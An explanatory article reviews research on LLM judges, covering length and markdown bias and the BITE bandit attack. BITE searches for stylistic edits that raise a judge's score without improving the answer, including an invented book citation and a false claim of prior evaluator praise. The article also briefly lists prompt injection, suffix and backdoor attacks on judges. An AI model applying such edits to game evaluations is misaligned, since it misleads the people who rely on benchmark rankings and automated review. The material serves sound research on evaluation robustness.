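# Manipulating LLM Judges with Stylistic Edits

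## What is an LLM judge, and what does it mean to game one?

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that people use to grade or compare other models' answers. Developers use one when a question has no single right answer. A short program can mark a multiple-choice exam but not a travel essay. Older automatic measures, which count the words a text shares with a reference text, miss most of what makes one essay better than another. Human graders do the job well but are slow and expensive, while a judge model does it for a few cents.

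Much of the case for trusting LLM judges goes back to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which compared GPT-4's verdicts with those of 58 human graders, most of them graduate students. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the humans on 85% of votes, and the humans agreed with one another on 81%. GPT-4 and the humans almost always agreed when two models differed greatly in quality, but agreement fell to about 70% when the models were close. The lower figure is more relevant to stylistic edits, because an answer and a restyled copy of it are about as close in quality as two answers can get.

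### Scores and verdicts

*Turning Bias into Bugs* (Yang, Hooi and colleagues, 2026), the central work on gaming judges through style, formally defines a judge as a function J : C → P(Y). C is everything the judge reads, a question plus one or two answers. Y is the set of outputs it may give, and P(Y) is the set of probability distributions over those outputs. The judge therefore gives each possible score a probability, and the user sees one score drawn from that distribution, so a second request can return a different score. In practice, the function is an ordinary language model with a prompt that lists what to value in an answer, or a model trained further for judging.

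In pointwise grading, the judge reads a question and a single answer and returns a number. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) lists 1 to 5, 1 to 10 and 0 to 100 among the common ranges. For example, a judge might read the question "Why is the sky blue?" and a paragraph about the scattering of sunlight, and return a 7 on a scale from 1 to 9.

In pairwise comparison, the judge reads a question and two answers, then picks the better answer or declares a tie. Zheng and colleagues give an example in which the user asks for three examples of how bond purchases by the US central bank affect daily life. One model, LLaMA-13B, returned a list that kept repeating the same phrase about the money supply. The other, Vicuna-13B, wrote three short paragraphs on interest rates, inflation and employment. GPT-4 preferred the second answer and called it relevant, accurate and more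 detailed. Most people would probably agree with the verdict, but GPT-4 missed a mistake in the fuller, tidier answer it chose. That answer claims that the purchases may push mortgage rates up, but buying bonds normally pushes rates down.

Pairwise comparison scales poorly because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Pointwise scoring needs fewer judgments, but it can miss small differences between two answers, and its scores may shift when the operator replaces the judge model.

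### The benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring, and four of them recur in the research on judges.

MT-Bench, also by Zheng and colleagues, has 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, including writing and mathematics. In its pointwise form, the judge scores the answer in each turn out of 10.

AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 instructions typical of what people ask a chatbot. For each one, a judge built on GPT-4 Turbo compares the candidate model's answer with a baseline model's and gives the probability that the candidate's is better (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*). The average of these probabilities is the candidate's win rate.

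*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) introduced Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult prompts. They were selected from 200,000 that users had typed into Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between anonymous models. The judge (GPT-4 Turbo or Gemini 1.5 Pro when the benchmark appeared) compares two answers to each prompt and rates on a five-point scale which is better and by how much. It rates each pair twice, with the answers in reverse order the second time, because judges tend to favour whichever answer comes first.

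*MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses LLM judges to grade scientific research rather than chat. It gives AI agents 201 research tasks based on machine-learning workshops, and the agents carry out a project and write a paper. Two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then review the paper for clarity, novelty, soundness and significance, and the benchmark averages their marks.

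Yang and colleagues take their chat prompts from AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard-Auto and have judges grade the answers pointwise, on a scale from 1 to 9, and pairwise, against answers by GPT-4o. They also use MLR-Bench for a case study of automated peer review. Their judges are o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, all released in late 2024 or 2025.

### What the attacker knows and wants

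Gaming a judge means raising an answer's grade without improving the answer. Security researchers use a threat model to describe who might do this and by what means. In the threat model that Yang and colleagues adopt, the attacker has an answer *a* to a question *q* and wants a new version *a′* that makes the same claims and gets the highest possible score J(*q*, *a′*). The attacker could be a developer who wants a higher leaderboard rank, or a researcher whose paper an automated reviewer will assess.

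This attacker sees only the judge's scores, not its weights (the numbers set during training) or its gradients (which would show how a small change in the input changes the output). A search under these conditions is a black-box attack. Anyone who rents a commercial model over the internet is in the same position. Queries cost money and providers limit their rate, so the attacker can make only a few, and the experiments allow 25 rounds per answer. In each round, a second, cheaper model rewrites the answer in a chosen way, the judge grades the result, and the attacker uses the grade to decide what to try next. BITE, the method of Yang and colleagues, makes that decision with a learning algorithm.

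Running 25 rounds on all 500 Arena-Hard-Auto prompts is affordable. Li and colleagues put the cost of judging one model on the benchmark, which takes 1,000 verdicts, at $20, so 25 rounds would have cost about $500 at 2024 prices, plus the cost of rewriting.

Access to the right judge is the harder condition to meet. It is easy to get for AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard-Auto, since their code is public and the judges are commercial models. Access is less certain when a conference reviews papers with a model. For that case, Yang and colleagues have to assume that several venues share a central reviewing system, so that an author can return to the same judge many times.

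### Why the meaning has to stay fixed

The argument depends on *a′* making the same claims as *a*. If an attacker supplies a missing step in a proof and the score rises from 6 to 8, the higher score is justified because the proof improved. If the attacker only breaks the paragraphs into bullet points, a judge of content alone should give the same score, so a consistent rise across many answers suggests a fault in the judge. Dubois and colleagues draw the same distinction in causal terms. The quality of an answer directly affects the verdict, and a feature such as length has a further, indirect effect, so they ask what the win rate would be if the candidate's answers were as long as the baseline's.

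Yang and colleagues try to keep the rewrites from improving the content of the answers. They start from answers by GPT-4.1-mini, a fairly strong model, which leaves less room for improvement. Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B, which does most of the rewriting, is small and unlikely to add much knowledge that the original answers lacked.

The distinction is not always clear, though, because headings and lists can make an answer easier to use, and a reader who prefers the tidier version is not making a mistake. Stylistic bias therefore means rewarding presentation more than it improves the answer, and that excess is hard to measure.

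Some of BITE's edits also follow the rule only loosely. One appends an invented book citation, and another adds a remark that most earlier evaluators thought highly of the answer. Yang and colleagues had GPT-5 rate how well each kind of edit kept the meaning, on a scale from −1 to 1. Padding the answer and converting it to JSON, a structured data format, both scored 1.000. The remark about earlier evaluators scored 0.940, and the invented citation scored lowest, at 0.717. Even 0.717 seems too high, because a made-up source adds a false claim to the answer. A judge that rewards it has made an error about evidence more than about style.

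### Biases, attacks and cruder tricks

A bias is a tendency measured over many answers, such as a judge giving higher scores to longer ones. It exists whether or not anyone exploits it, and a length bias would do little harm to a ranking if all models wrote at the same length. An attack is a search for edits that exploit such biases to raise the score of a particular answer.

AlpacaEval moved from the first situation towards the second. Its designers did not correct for length and style, because human graders had shown preferences similar to the judge's. Dubois and colleagues report that once the benchmark became a public leaderboard, AI systems proved able to exploit these preferences far more than human graders would probably have allowed. More generally, length may predict quality fairly well while nobody is trying to please the judge, but it predicts less once developers write for the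 score. Dubois and colleagues call a metric "length gameable" if simply telling a model to be more or less verbose significantly changes the metric's result. Such a blanket instruction needs no search or feedback, whereas BITE adapts its edits to the judge and to each answer.

Style is only one way to mislead a judge. Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, a survey of 45 papers, separate attacks on judges from attacks that use a judge as an instrument. Stylistic editing falls on the first side of that division, where it has some blunter neighbours:

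- Prompt injection hides an instruction to the judge inside the answer.
- Suffix attacks append a meaningless string that pushes up the score of whatever stands before it.
- A "null model" gives the same constant reply to every question and wins through flaws in the way the evaluation works.
- A backdoor is a secret trigger that an attacker plants while the judge is in training, and that later controls its verdict.

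A backdoor requires access to the judge's training. The other three add something that doesn't belong in an answer, and a filter can look for it. A good stylistic edit produces an answer that someone might have written anyway. The remark about earlier evaluators is an exception among BITE's edits because it could only be meant for the judge, and one could fairly count it as a mild prompt injection.

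### Measuring success

One measure of how well an attack works is the score lift, which is the score of the edited answer minus the score of the original, J(*q*, *a′*) − J(*q*, *a*). The same lift can be large on one scale and small on another. In pointwise grading, Yang and colleagues use a scale from 1 to 9, so a lift of 1 is an eighth of the range. For pairwise comparison, they convert verdicts to numbers. On AlpacaEval, a win is +1 and a loss is −1, so a lift of 1 is half the range. On Arena-Hard-Auto, verdicts have five steps from +2 to −2, so a lift of 1 is a quarter of the range.

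The attack success rate is the share of answers whose grade improves after editing, but Yang and colleagues define improvement in two ways. In a footnote, they count any strictly higher score. In the table that breaks their results down by question type, they count only a rise of at least one point in pointwise grading, or a verdict that flips in the attacker's favour in pairwise comparison. The two definitions are equivalent for pointwise grading if the judge gives only whole-number scores, but they can differ considerably for pairwise comparison. For example, an answer on Arena-Hard-Auto that moves from a heavy defeat (−2) to a narrow one (−1) counts as a success under the first definition but not the second, because it still loses.

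The paper's headline success rate of above 65% probably uses the stricter definition, since the lowest rate for BITE in the table with that definition is 65.0%. Under either definition, some successes could be luck, because a judge's scores vary randomly and an unchanged answer can score higher on a second grading. A one-point threshold removes only the smallest of these chance gains.

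## Which features of style move a judge's verdict?

Researchers tested length first. Zheng and colleagues took 23 MT-Bench answers that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, then put the reworded items before the originals, so a list of five items became a list of ten that made each point twice. A judge failed if it called the padded answer better. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each failed on 91.3% of the answers (21 of 23), and GPT-4 failed on 8.7% (2 of 23). The judges always called two identical answers a tie, so the failures were not random choices between equal answers.

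Few real answers repeat themselves so plainly. Milder padding is a more realistic test, but Gu and colleagues point out that expanding an answer may also change its fluency or style, and those changes, rather than the added length, may affect the verdict. Researchers can instead compare answers that already differ in length, but the longer answer may also be the better one.

### Length and human preference

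In *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) compared answers that naturally differed in length. Vicuna-7B wrote 100 answers to each of three creative prompts, and GPT-4 judged pairs of these answers in both orders. GPT-4 tended to pick the longer answer, and almost always did when the difference in length was large.

To check whether the longer answers were better, Saito and colleagues compared GPT-4's verdicts with human choices in HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which people marked the more helpful of two chatbot responses. GPT-4 mostly agreed with people when they had chosen the longer response, but agreement was low when they had chosen the shorter one, because GPT-4 still favored the longer one.

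They define verbosity bias as the gap between these two cases. Number the two answers 0 and 1. Let Y be the number of the answer that the human prefers, Y′ the one that the judge prefers, and S the longer one. Then:

verbosity bias = P(Y′ ≠ Y | S ≠ Y) − P(Y′ ≠ Y | S = Y)

The score is how often the judge contradicts the human when the human prefers the shorter answer, minus how often it does so when the human prefers the longer one. A judge that always picks the longer answer scores 1, and one that always picks the shorter answer scores −1. GPT-4 scored 0.328 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.428.

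Suppose people compare 400 pairs of answers and prefer the longer answer in 300 and the shorter in 100. A judge disagrees with them in 45 of the 300 and 45 of the 100, so its verbosity bias is 0.45 − 0.15 = 0.30. But it picks the longer answer 255 + 45 = 300 times, as often as people do. The score is positive only because the same number of mistakes is a larger share of the smaller group.

This matters for GPT-4's 0.328 because people in HH-RLHF also tended to favour longer responses. Saito and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 prefers longer answers more than humans do, but their measure supports a weaker claim, that GPT-4 disagrees with people more often when people choose the shorter answer. The formula also doesn't account for how much longer the longer answer is, so they advise plotting agreement against the difference in length as well.

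### Five judges from 2025

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) returned to constructed pairs, with newer judges and more controls. Between April and June 2025, Soumik tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B.

Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the test material for 50 questions, ten each on mathematics, coding, facts, creative writing and following instructions. For the length test, it wrote a base answer to each question (64 words on average) and an expanded version (178 words) that elaborated without adding facts. For the layout test, it wrote the same content once in plain prose and once in markdown, the markup that produces headings, bullet points and bold type in chatbot answers. The judges saw each layout pair in both orders. Since the content of a pair is supposed to be the same, the correct verdict is always a tie.

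The bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer (or markdown) answer minus the share for the other one. It runs from −1 to +1, and ties count for neither side. Llama's +0.44 on length could therefore mean that it chose the longer answer 72% of the time and the shorter one 28%, or that it chose the longer answer 44% of the time and declared a tie in the other 56%.

| Judge | Bias towards the longer answer | Bias towards markdown | Markdown chosen on 30 pairs that people also judged |
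|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 | 90% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 | 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 | 83% |
| Two human annotators | – | – | 57% |

Llama and the two Gemini models show the familiar preference for length, but GPT-4o and Claude do not. Claude's value of −0.12 could be chance rather than a preference for brevity, since over 50 pairs it amounts to only six more verdicts for the shorter answer than for the longer one. The values also depend on the judge's prompt. GPT-4o's rose from −0.04 to +0.26 when the prompt asked it to reason step by step before its verdict.

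As a control, Soumik cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length, so that the longer version was more complete. Each of the five judges chose the complete answer in at least 88% of cases. Claude and GPT-4o can therefore favor a longer answer when the extra length adds content.

In 16 of the 50 pairs in the padding test, however, the version that Gemini Flash was supposed to expand came out shorter than the base answer. Soumik scores these pairs by actual length, so the direction of the length comparison is correct, but they do not test padding as intended because the longer text is the unpadded base answer.

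### Layout

For every judge except Llama, layout had a larger effect than length. The effect of layout varied by subject. On mathematics questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude chose markdown in all 20 comparisons. On creative writing, Claude showed no preference (0.00), Gemini Pro slightly preferred markdown (+0.25), and GPT-4o clearly preferred prose (−0.45). This pattern is partly reasonable, because a numbered layout helps a reader follow a calculation but does little for a story.

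Soumik and one volunteer judged 30 of the pairs, with the formatting rendered, to see whether people also prefer markdown. One chose markdown 63% of the time and the other 50%, an average of 57%. They agreed on only 53% of the pairs, not much better than chance, so the choice was close to a toss-up for them. Four of the five LLM judges chose markdown on 73% to 97% of the same pairs, while the fifth, GPT-4o, chose it on 53%, close to the human average.

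Only two people annotated the pairs, and one of them had designed the test. Soumik puts the margin of error on the human figure at about 13 percentage points, which would allow a true rate of up to 70%. Gemini Pro's 97% is well above that, and Llama's 73% is just above it. But Llama called most of the remaining pairs ties and chose prose on just 3%, so its preference is more lopsided than the 73% suggests.

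The bias score measures how consistently a judge prefers a layout, not how strongly. A judge with only a slight preference for markdown would score +1 if it never called a tie. In 400 MT-Bench comparisons that Soumik also ran, 24% of the human labels were ties. Claude matched that figure, but the other four judges called ties in only 3% to 4% of cases. Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024) also report fewer ties from the model judge than from people in *PARIKSHA*, a comparison of human and GPT-4 evaluations in ten Indian languages. Soumik's scores therefore show that layout can decide between answers with the same content, but not how large a difference in quality it can outweigh.

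### Tone against correctness

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) came closer to answering this question in *Style Outweighs Substance*. They made four altered sets of the Arena-Hard-Auto answers from the best-scoring model in their study, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3 8B. For three sets, they instructed GPT-4o mini to rewrite the answers without changing any factual claim, making one set as repetitive and plain as possible, another as short as possible, and the third obnoxious and irritating in tone. For the fourth, they kept the style and changed one important fact in each answer by hand, such as turning "always holds" into "never holds".

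GPT-4o mini also served as the judge. The table shows the share of the original score lost with each change. The last column applies that loss to a hypothetical starting win rate of 40%.

| Change to the answers | Loss of score | A 40% win rate would become |
|---|---|---|
| Repetitive and plain | 8% | 37% |
| One important fact wrong | 13% | 35% |
| As short as possible | 63% | 15% |
| Sarcastic | 96% | under 2% |

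A rude tone counted against an answer about seven times as much as a false statement did. The comparison is uneven, though, because the tone ran through the whole answer while the error affected one fact. GPT-4o mini is also a small model and may have missed many of the errors. In that case, the result reflects the limits of its knowledge more than the weight it gives to accuracy. The experiment also has no human baseline, and plenty of people would reject a rude answer too.

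The penalty for brevity is more informative, since the short versions should have kept all the original claims, but compression may have removed explanations that a reader would want. All four changes also made the answers worse or plainer. They show how much a bad style can hurt an answer, but someone gaming a judge needs to know how much a good style can help.

In a second experiment, Feuer and colleagues asked four judges (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) for an overall preference and for separate preferences on five criteria. They then correlated each criterion's scores with the overall scores across the models they were ranking, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The average correlation across the four judges was 0.999 for style, 0.963 for completeness, 0.881 for correctness, 0.727 for safety and 0.114 for conciseness.

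This correlation cannot establish Feuer and colleagues' interpretation that judges implicitly give style the most weight. The same judge supplied all the ratings, so its style rating may repeat its general impression of the answer. Correctness ratings also correlated closely with the overall score, perhaps because models that write well tend to know more. The conciseness result is easier to interpret, since conciseness ratings had almost no relation to the overall score even though the prompt listed conciseness as a criterion.

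There is little evidence on tone beyond the sarcastic rewrite. Soumik lists formal versus casual register, tables and code blocks among the features that the markdown test leaves out. Gu and colleagues describe a related tendency called concreteness bias. Judges favour answers that cite authorities, give figures or use technical terms, and they may do so regardless of whether the details are correct.

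### When is the preference an error?

A longer answer often deserves a higher grade because it tells the reader more. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tried to separate this effect from length itself. They model the quality that a judge sees in an answer z to a question x as a sum of two parts:

Q(z | x) ∝ D(z | x) + H(z | x)

D is "desirability", which covers properties that do not depend on length, such as correctness and consistency. H is "information mass", the amount of information in the answer. They estimate it with entropy, a statistical measure of how much a text varies. Their judge was the November 2023 version of GPT-4, which also wrote the baseline answers on AlpacaEval.

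Hu and colleagues tripled an answer's length without adding information by pasting it three times in a row, and its win rate against the original fell below 50%. Answers full of broad, unrelated detail also lost. Answers produced by asking for more relevant detail won more often.

They also had GPT-4 write answers in five ranges of length and compared them with the usual baseline, whose answers averaged 364 words. With GPT-4 as the judge, the win rate rose from 21% for answers of about 146 words to 71% for answers of about 708 words, then dropped to 67% at about 913 words.

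Hu and colleagues then had 25 people from the technology industry compare the same kinds of answers. GPT-4's concise answers beat the baseline in 10.8% of human verdicts and 16.0% of the GPT-4 judge's verdicts. For its detailed answers, the figures were 61.6% and 65.8%. Detail therefore raised the win rate by 50.8 points with people and 49.9 with the judge. The gains were also nearly equal for Llama 3 70B's answers, while for Qwen1.5 72B's answers the gain was larger with people. So on these questions, detail did not, on average, raise win rates more with the GPT-4 judge than with people.

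Averages can hide bad individual verdicts. In one example, the question asked whether a tweet was offensive. GPT-4 preferred an answer of several hundred words, while people chose a much shorter one because the question did not need a long answer.

The entropy estimate is the weak part of this work because it rises steadily with word count, so it can do little to separate information from length. The tripled answers are better evidence, and they are consistent with GPT-4's good result on the repeated lists. But both findings concern GPT-4. Soumik's Llama and Gemini judges preferred expansions that were mostly filler, which is hard to explain as a preference for information. Whether a preference for length is an error therefore depends on the judge, and a result for one model may not hold for another.

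Whether a judge's preference for long answers counts as an error depends on the purpose of the grading. Saito and colleagues note that a judge that replaces human raters in training only has to reproduce their choices, including any preference for length. By that standard, GPT-4 does well in the comparison by Hu and colleagues. In a benchmark meant to measure correctness, the same preference would be an error even if every human shared it. The preference also depends on the task. Saito and colleagues cite research in which GPT-4 preferred shorter summaries when it graded them one at a time.

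The case that judges are making an error is stronger for markdown than for length, because layout influenced most of the judges but hardly affected people's preferences. However, the human study behind the markdown comparison was much smaller.

### Where the preferences come from

One explanation starts with human raters. Developers commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare two answers and a reward model learns to give the chosen one a higher score. The chatbot then trains to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Saito and colleagues give the standard quantity that the reward model minimises, averaged over all the comparisons:

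−log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) )

Here r is the reward model's score for an answer, and σ turns the difference between two scores into a number between 0 and 1. The loss falls whenever the chosen answer's score rises relative to the other answer's, whatever feature of the text causes the change. If people mostly choose longer answers, the model can easily reduce the loss by giving longer answers higher scores.

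Hu and colleagues found signs of this in the training data. In 14 widely used preference datasets, the chosen answers were generally longer than the rejected ones. They also ran ten public reward models on concise, ordinary and detailed answers by GPT-4. All ten gave the detailed answers the highest average score and the concise ones the lowest. A judge built on a model that went through such training could inherit the preference for longer, more detailed answers. However, some of the detailed answers probably were better, so the scores alone do not show a bias. Saito and colleagues consider the same explanation for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and leave the cause open.

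People choose markdown 57% of the time, so human taste does not obviously explain why a judge would choose it 97% of the time. Training may teach the judge to predict the more popular choice. If 57% of raters prefer markdown, the best single guess for any pair is markdown, and a judge that always gives its best guess will pick markdown every time. This conjecture does not yet explain why GPT-4o behaved like the human annotators.

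Another explanation is that judges give higher scores to text they can easily predict. Researchers measure predictability with perplexity, which is low when a model assigns high probability to each successive word or word fragment. A judge with this tendency would favour answers that resemble its own writing. It might also favour padding, since a restatement is easy to predict from the text before it.

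In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) took the idea that judges favour predictable text from earlier work by Wataoka and colleagues and tested it on a different bias, the preference of many judges for answers in English. They had M-Prometheus-14B, a model trained to judge in several languages, compare English and Chinese answers. The judge tended to prefer answers with lower perplexity, meaning more predictable text, but the correlation was only about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounted for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation in its preferences. At equal perplexity, the judge still leaned towards English. Predictability was therefore at most a partial cause in that setting. The study varied language, not length or layout, so its result is only indirect evidence about style.

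## How does a bandit find the edits that a judge rewards?

Padding an answer would have helped with Soumik's Llama judge but not with Claude Sonnet 4, which strongly preferred markdown instead. An attacker who doesn't know a judge's preferences has to find them by trial. Trying eight kinds of edit once each takes only eight queries, but the attacker can also combine edits, and there are 512 ways to apply three in a row. With a budget of 25 rounds, the attacker must decide after every score whether to reuse a successful edit or try a different one.

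In a bandit problem, named after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine, a gambler faces several machines with unknown payouts and learns only about the machine she plays. In a contextual bandit, she also sees information before each choice that may help her predict which machine will pay. BITE, short for "bias exploration and exploitation", treats each kind of edit as a machine. The context is the question and the current answer, and the payout is the change in the judge's score.

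### One round of BITE

Yang and colleagues start with an unedited answer and get its score from the judge. The answer and its score go into a pool that holds at most three answers. Each round then has six steps:

1. BITE draws an answer from the pool at random.
2. An embedding model turns the question and the answer into a vector x, a list of numbers that represents their meaning.
3. LinUCB, the bandit algorithm, uses x and the rewards so far to pick one of eight edits.
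4. A helper model, Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B, applies the edit.
5. The judge scores the new answer. The reward r is this score minus the score of the answer that the helper edited.
6. BITE updates its records for the edit and adds the new answer to the pool. If the pool now holds four answers, the one with the lowest score drops out.

After 25 rounds, the attacker keeps the best answer found. In pointwise grading, the search takes 26 judge calls, including one for the original answer. Pairwise comparison takes twice as many, because Yang and colleagues have the judge compare each pair of answers in both orders and average the two verdicts.

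BITE rewards each edit by how much it changes the score of the version it was applied to, not the original answer's score. If padding raises an answer from 6 to 7 and an emoji then leaves it at 7, the emoji earns 0, even though the answer still scores one point above the original. This credits each gain to the edit that produced it, but it also makes an edit's reward depend on when BITE uses it. An edit that would add three points to an answer scoring 5 can add only one to an answer scoring 8, because the scale stops at 9.

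Edits accumulate because BITE has no step for undoing them. Once three edited answers outscore the original, the original leaves the pool and every later version builds on an edited one. BITE drops answers based only on their scores, so three near-copies could fill the pool, although Yang and colleagues say it keeps a diverse set of strong answers.

Lucky scores can also mislead the search. If an answer that usually gets a 7 happens to get an 8, BITE stores the 8 and doesn't have the judge score that answer again. Later edits to it will then tend to get negative rewards, even if they do no harm.

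### The eight edits

Yang and colleagues compiled the edits from earlier research on the biases of LLM judges:

- **Length:** add redundant sentences that stay on the topic and bring in no new facts.
- **Markdown:** add a little formatting, such as bold type or a header.
- **JSON:** rearrange the answer into labelled fields, as a program might store it.
- **Emoji:** add an emoji.
- **Cheerful tone:** reword the answer in a very cheerful tone at about the same length.
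- **Invented citation:** append a plausible reference to a book that does not exist.
- **Claimed popularity:** add a remark that most earlier evaluators rated the answer highly.
- **Irrelevant detail:** work in a loosely related fact that contributes nothing to the answer.

An edit can be worth including even if it doesn't work on every judge, because the bandit can drop it after a trial or two. But trying all eight edits once takes about a third of the 25-round budget.

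Nearly all the edits add something to the answer, and none is meant to shorten it or remove its formatting. BITE therefore has no obvious way to exploit a judge that rewards brevity or, like GPT-4o on creative writing, plain prose.

### How LinUCB chooses an edit

LinUCB comes from web advertising and news. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) introduced it to choose stories for Yahoo's front page. Each article was an option, a click was the reward, and the context described the visitor. If a visitor ignored a story about iPods, Yahoo did not learn whether the same person would have clicked on one about retirement plans. Similarly, when BITE tries an emoji, it does not learn what reward markdown would have earned.

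The algorithm assumes that the expected reward of edit b is a weighted sum of the numbers in x:

E[r | x] = x·θ_b

Here θ_b is a list of weights, one for each number in x, and every edit has its own list. To estimate the weights, LinUCB keeps two records for each edit. The matrix A_b starts as the identity matrix I, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the vector v_b starts at zero. After edit b earns the reward r in context x, the algorithm makes three updates:

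A_b ← A_b + xxᵀ

v_b ← v_b + r x

θ_b = A_b⁻¹v_b

A_b records the contexts in which BITE has tried the edit, and v_b adds up the same contexts weighted by their rewards. Combining them in this way is ridge regression, a version of ordinary line-fitting that pulls the weights towards zero. Starting A_b at I creates this pull, which keeps a single lucky reward from producing an extreme estimate. BITE updates only the chosen edit's A_b and v_b, so a good result for markdown doesn't change the estimate for emoji.

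LinUCB then gives every edit a priority and picks the highest:

priority of b = x·θ_b + α√(xᵀA_b⁻¹x)

The first part, x·θ_b, is the estimated reward. An algorithm that chose edits by this estimate alone might settle on a mediocre edit because it had never tried a better one. The square root measures how uncertain the estimate is. It is large when BITE has rarely tried the edit in contexts like x, and it shrinks with each trial, so it acts as a bonus for exploration. The number α scales this bonus.

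The sum is an optimistic estimate of what the edit might earn, called an "upper confidence bound" (the "UCB" in the algorithm's name). If the estimate is right, the attacker gains a higher score; otherwise, the trial lowers the edit's priority and BITE tries another. A simpler method, ε-greedy, usually picks the edit with the best average and occasionally picks one at random. On Yahoo's data, Li and colleagues found that upper confidence bounds generally earned more clicks than ε-greedy, because random exploration also tries articles that have already done badly.

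### A worked example

Suppose that α = 1 and that x has length 1 and stays the same from round to round. The length is realistic because BITE uses a family of embedding models that, according to Hugging Face's model page *multi qa minilm l6 dot v1 en*, scale every vector to length 1.

For an untried edit, the estimated reward is 0 and the bonus is √(x·x) = 1, so all eight edits start with a priority of 1. BITE has to break the tie arbitrarily. After one trial of an edit, A_b = I + xxᵀ and A_b⁻¹x = x/2. The estimated reward is therefore r/2, and the bonus falls to √½ ≈ 0.707.

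If the edit raised the score by one point, its priority is 0.5 + 0.707 = 1.207. This beats the untried edits, so BITE uses it again. If the edit left the score unchanged, its priority is 0.707 and BITE tries a new one. After n trials of an edit in the same context, the formula becomes:

priority = (sum of its rewards)/(n + 1) + α/√(n + 1)

The table follows five rounds of an invented run that starts from an answer with a score of 6.

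| Round | Edit | Score before and after | Reward | Priority of the edit afterwards | Scores in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Emoji | 6 → 6 | 0 | 0.707 | 6, 6 |
| 2 | Length | 6 → 7 | +1 | 1.207 | 7, 6, 6 |
| 3 | Length | 7 → 7 | 0 | 0.911 | 7, 7, 6 |
| 4 | Markdown | 7 → 8 | +1 | 1.207 | 8, 7, 7 |
| 5 | Markdown | 8 → 7 | −1 | 0.577 | 8, 7, 7 |

In round 6, BITE would pick one of the five untried edits, which still have a priority of 1. The answer has gained two points so far, and the attacker lost only one query on the failed rewrite in round 5.

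But markdown, which produced the best answer, now has the lowest priority. Its second trial was on an answer that already had markdown, and LinUCB counts that as another trial of the same thing. An edit can work well the first time and badly when repeated, but LinUCB could learn this only if x changed noticeably when an answer gained formatting.

The choice of α matters a lot in such a short search. While some edits are still untried, BITE repeats an edit right after its first trial only if the reward was greater than 0.586α. Li and colleagues give the formula α = 1 + √(ln(2/δ)/2), where δ is the accepted chance that the true expected reward lies outside the confidence interval. For δ = 5%, α is 2.36 and the threshold is about 1.38, so BITE would move on to other edits after a one-point gain.

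Li and colleagues warn that their formula for α may give too large a value, and they tuned α on a day of Yahoo traffic with about 4.7 million events. Yang and colleagues do not report their α, so it is unclear how soon BITE began to repeat successful edits in their experiments. The effect of α also depends on the scoring scale. With α = 1, a gain of half a point in pairwise comparison gives a priority of only 0.957, although half a point is a quarter of AlpacaEval's range.

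Yang and colleagues plot the exploration bonus, which shrinks steadily over the 25 rounds, and present this as direct evidence that BITE is learning. The evidence is weak because the formula for the bonus contains no rewards. In a constant context, the bonus is α/√(n + 1) after n trials, so it would shrink the same way if the judge gave random scores.

### What the regret bound guarantees

The paper also offers a mathematical guarantee. Regret is the reward that an algorithm loses by not always choosing the best edit. If b_t is the edit that BITE chooses in round t, and x_t is the context, the regret over T rounds is:

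R_T = Σ_t (max_b x_t·θ_b − x_t·θ_{b_t})

A real judge's scores will not follow a weighted sum exactly, so Yang and colleagues add a mismatch term to the model. They prove that, with high probability,

R_T = Õ(dK√T + ζdKT)

The symbols have these meanings:

- d is the number of entries in x. For BITE's embedding model it is 384, according to the model page, Hugging Face's *all-MiniLM-L6-v2*.
- K is the number of edits, 8. (The paper also uses K for the size of the pool, which is 3.)
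- T is the number of rounds, 25.
- ζ is the typical distance, in score points, between the judge's average reward and the weighted sum. It is a root-mean-square average over the rounds.
- Õ means that the expression leaves out constant factors and logarithms.

The term dK√T is the loss from learning. It grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so its average per round falls over time. The term ζdKT is the loss from using a linear model for a judge that isn't linear, and it grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Yang and colleagues conclude that BITE is "provably robust" and that its performance declines gradually as the mismatch between the linear model and the judge grows.

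At the paper's settings, the bound guarantees nothing. It allows a loss of 384 × 8 × √25 = 15,360 points while the algorithm learns. Scores run from 1 to 9, so a round can lose at most 8 points, and even an algorithm that picked the worst edit in all 25 rounds would lose at most 200.

A longer search would not help much. If we ignore constants and logarithms, dK√T drops below the largest possible loss only after about 147,000 rounds on a single question. The mismatch term adds 3,072ζ per round, so it stays above the largest possible loss however long the search runs, unless ζ is below about 0.0026 points. A language model's scores are unlikely to fit a weighted sum that closely.

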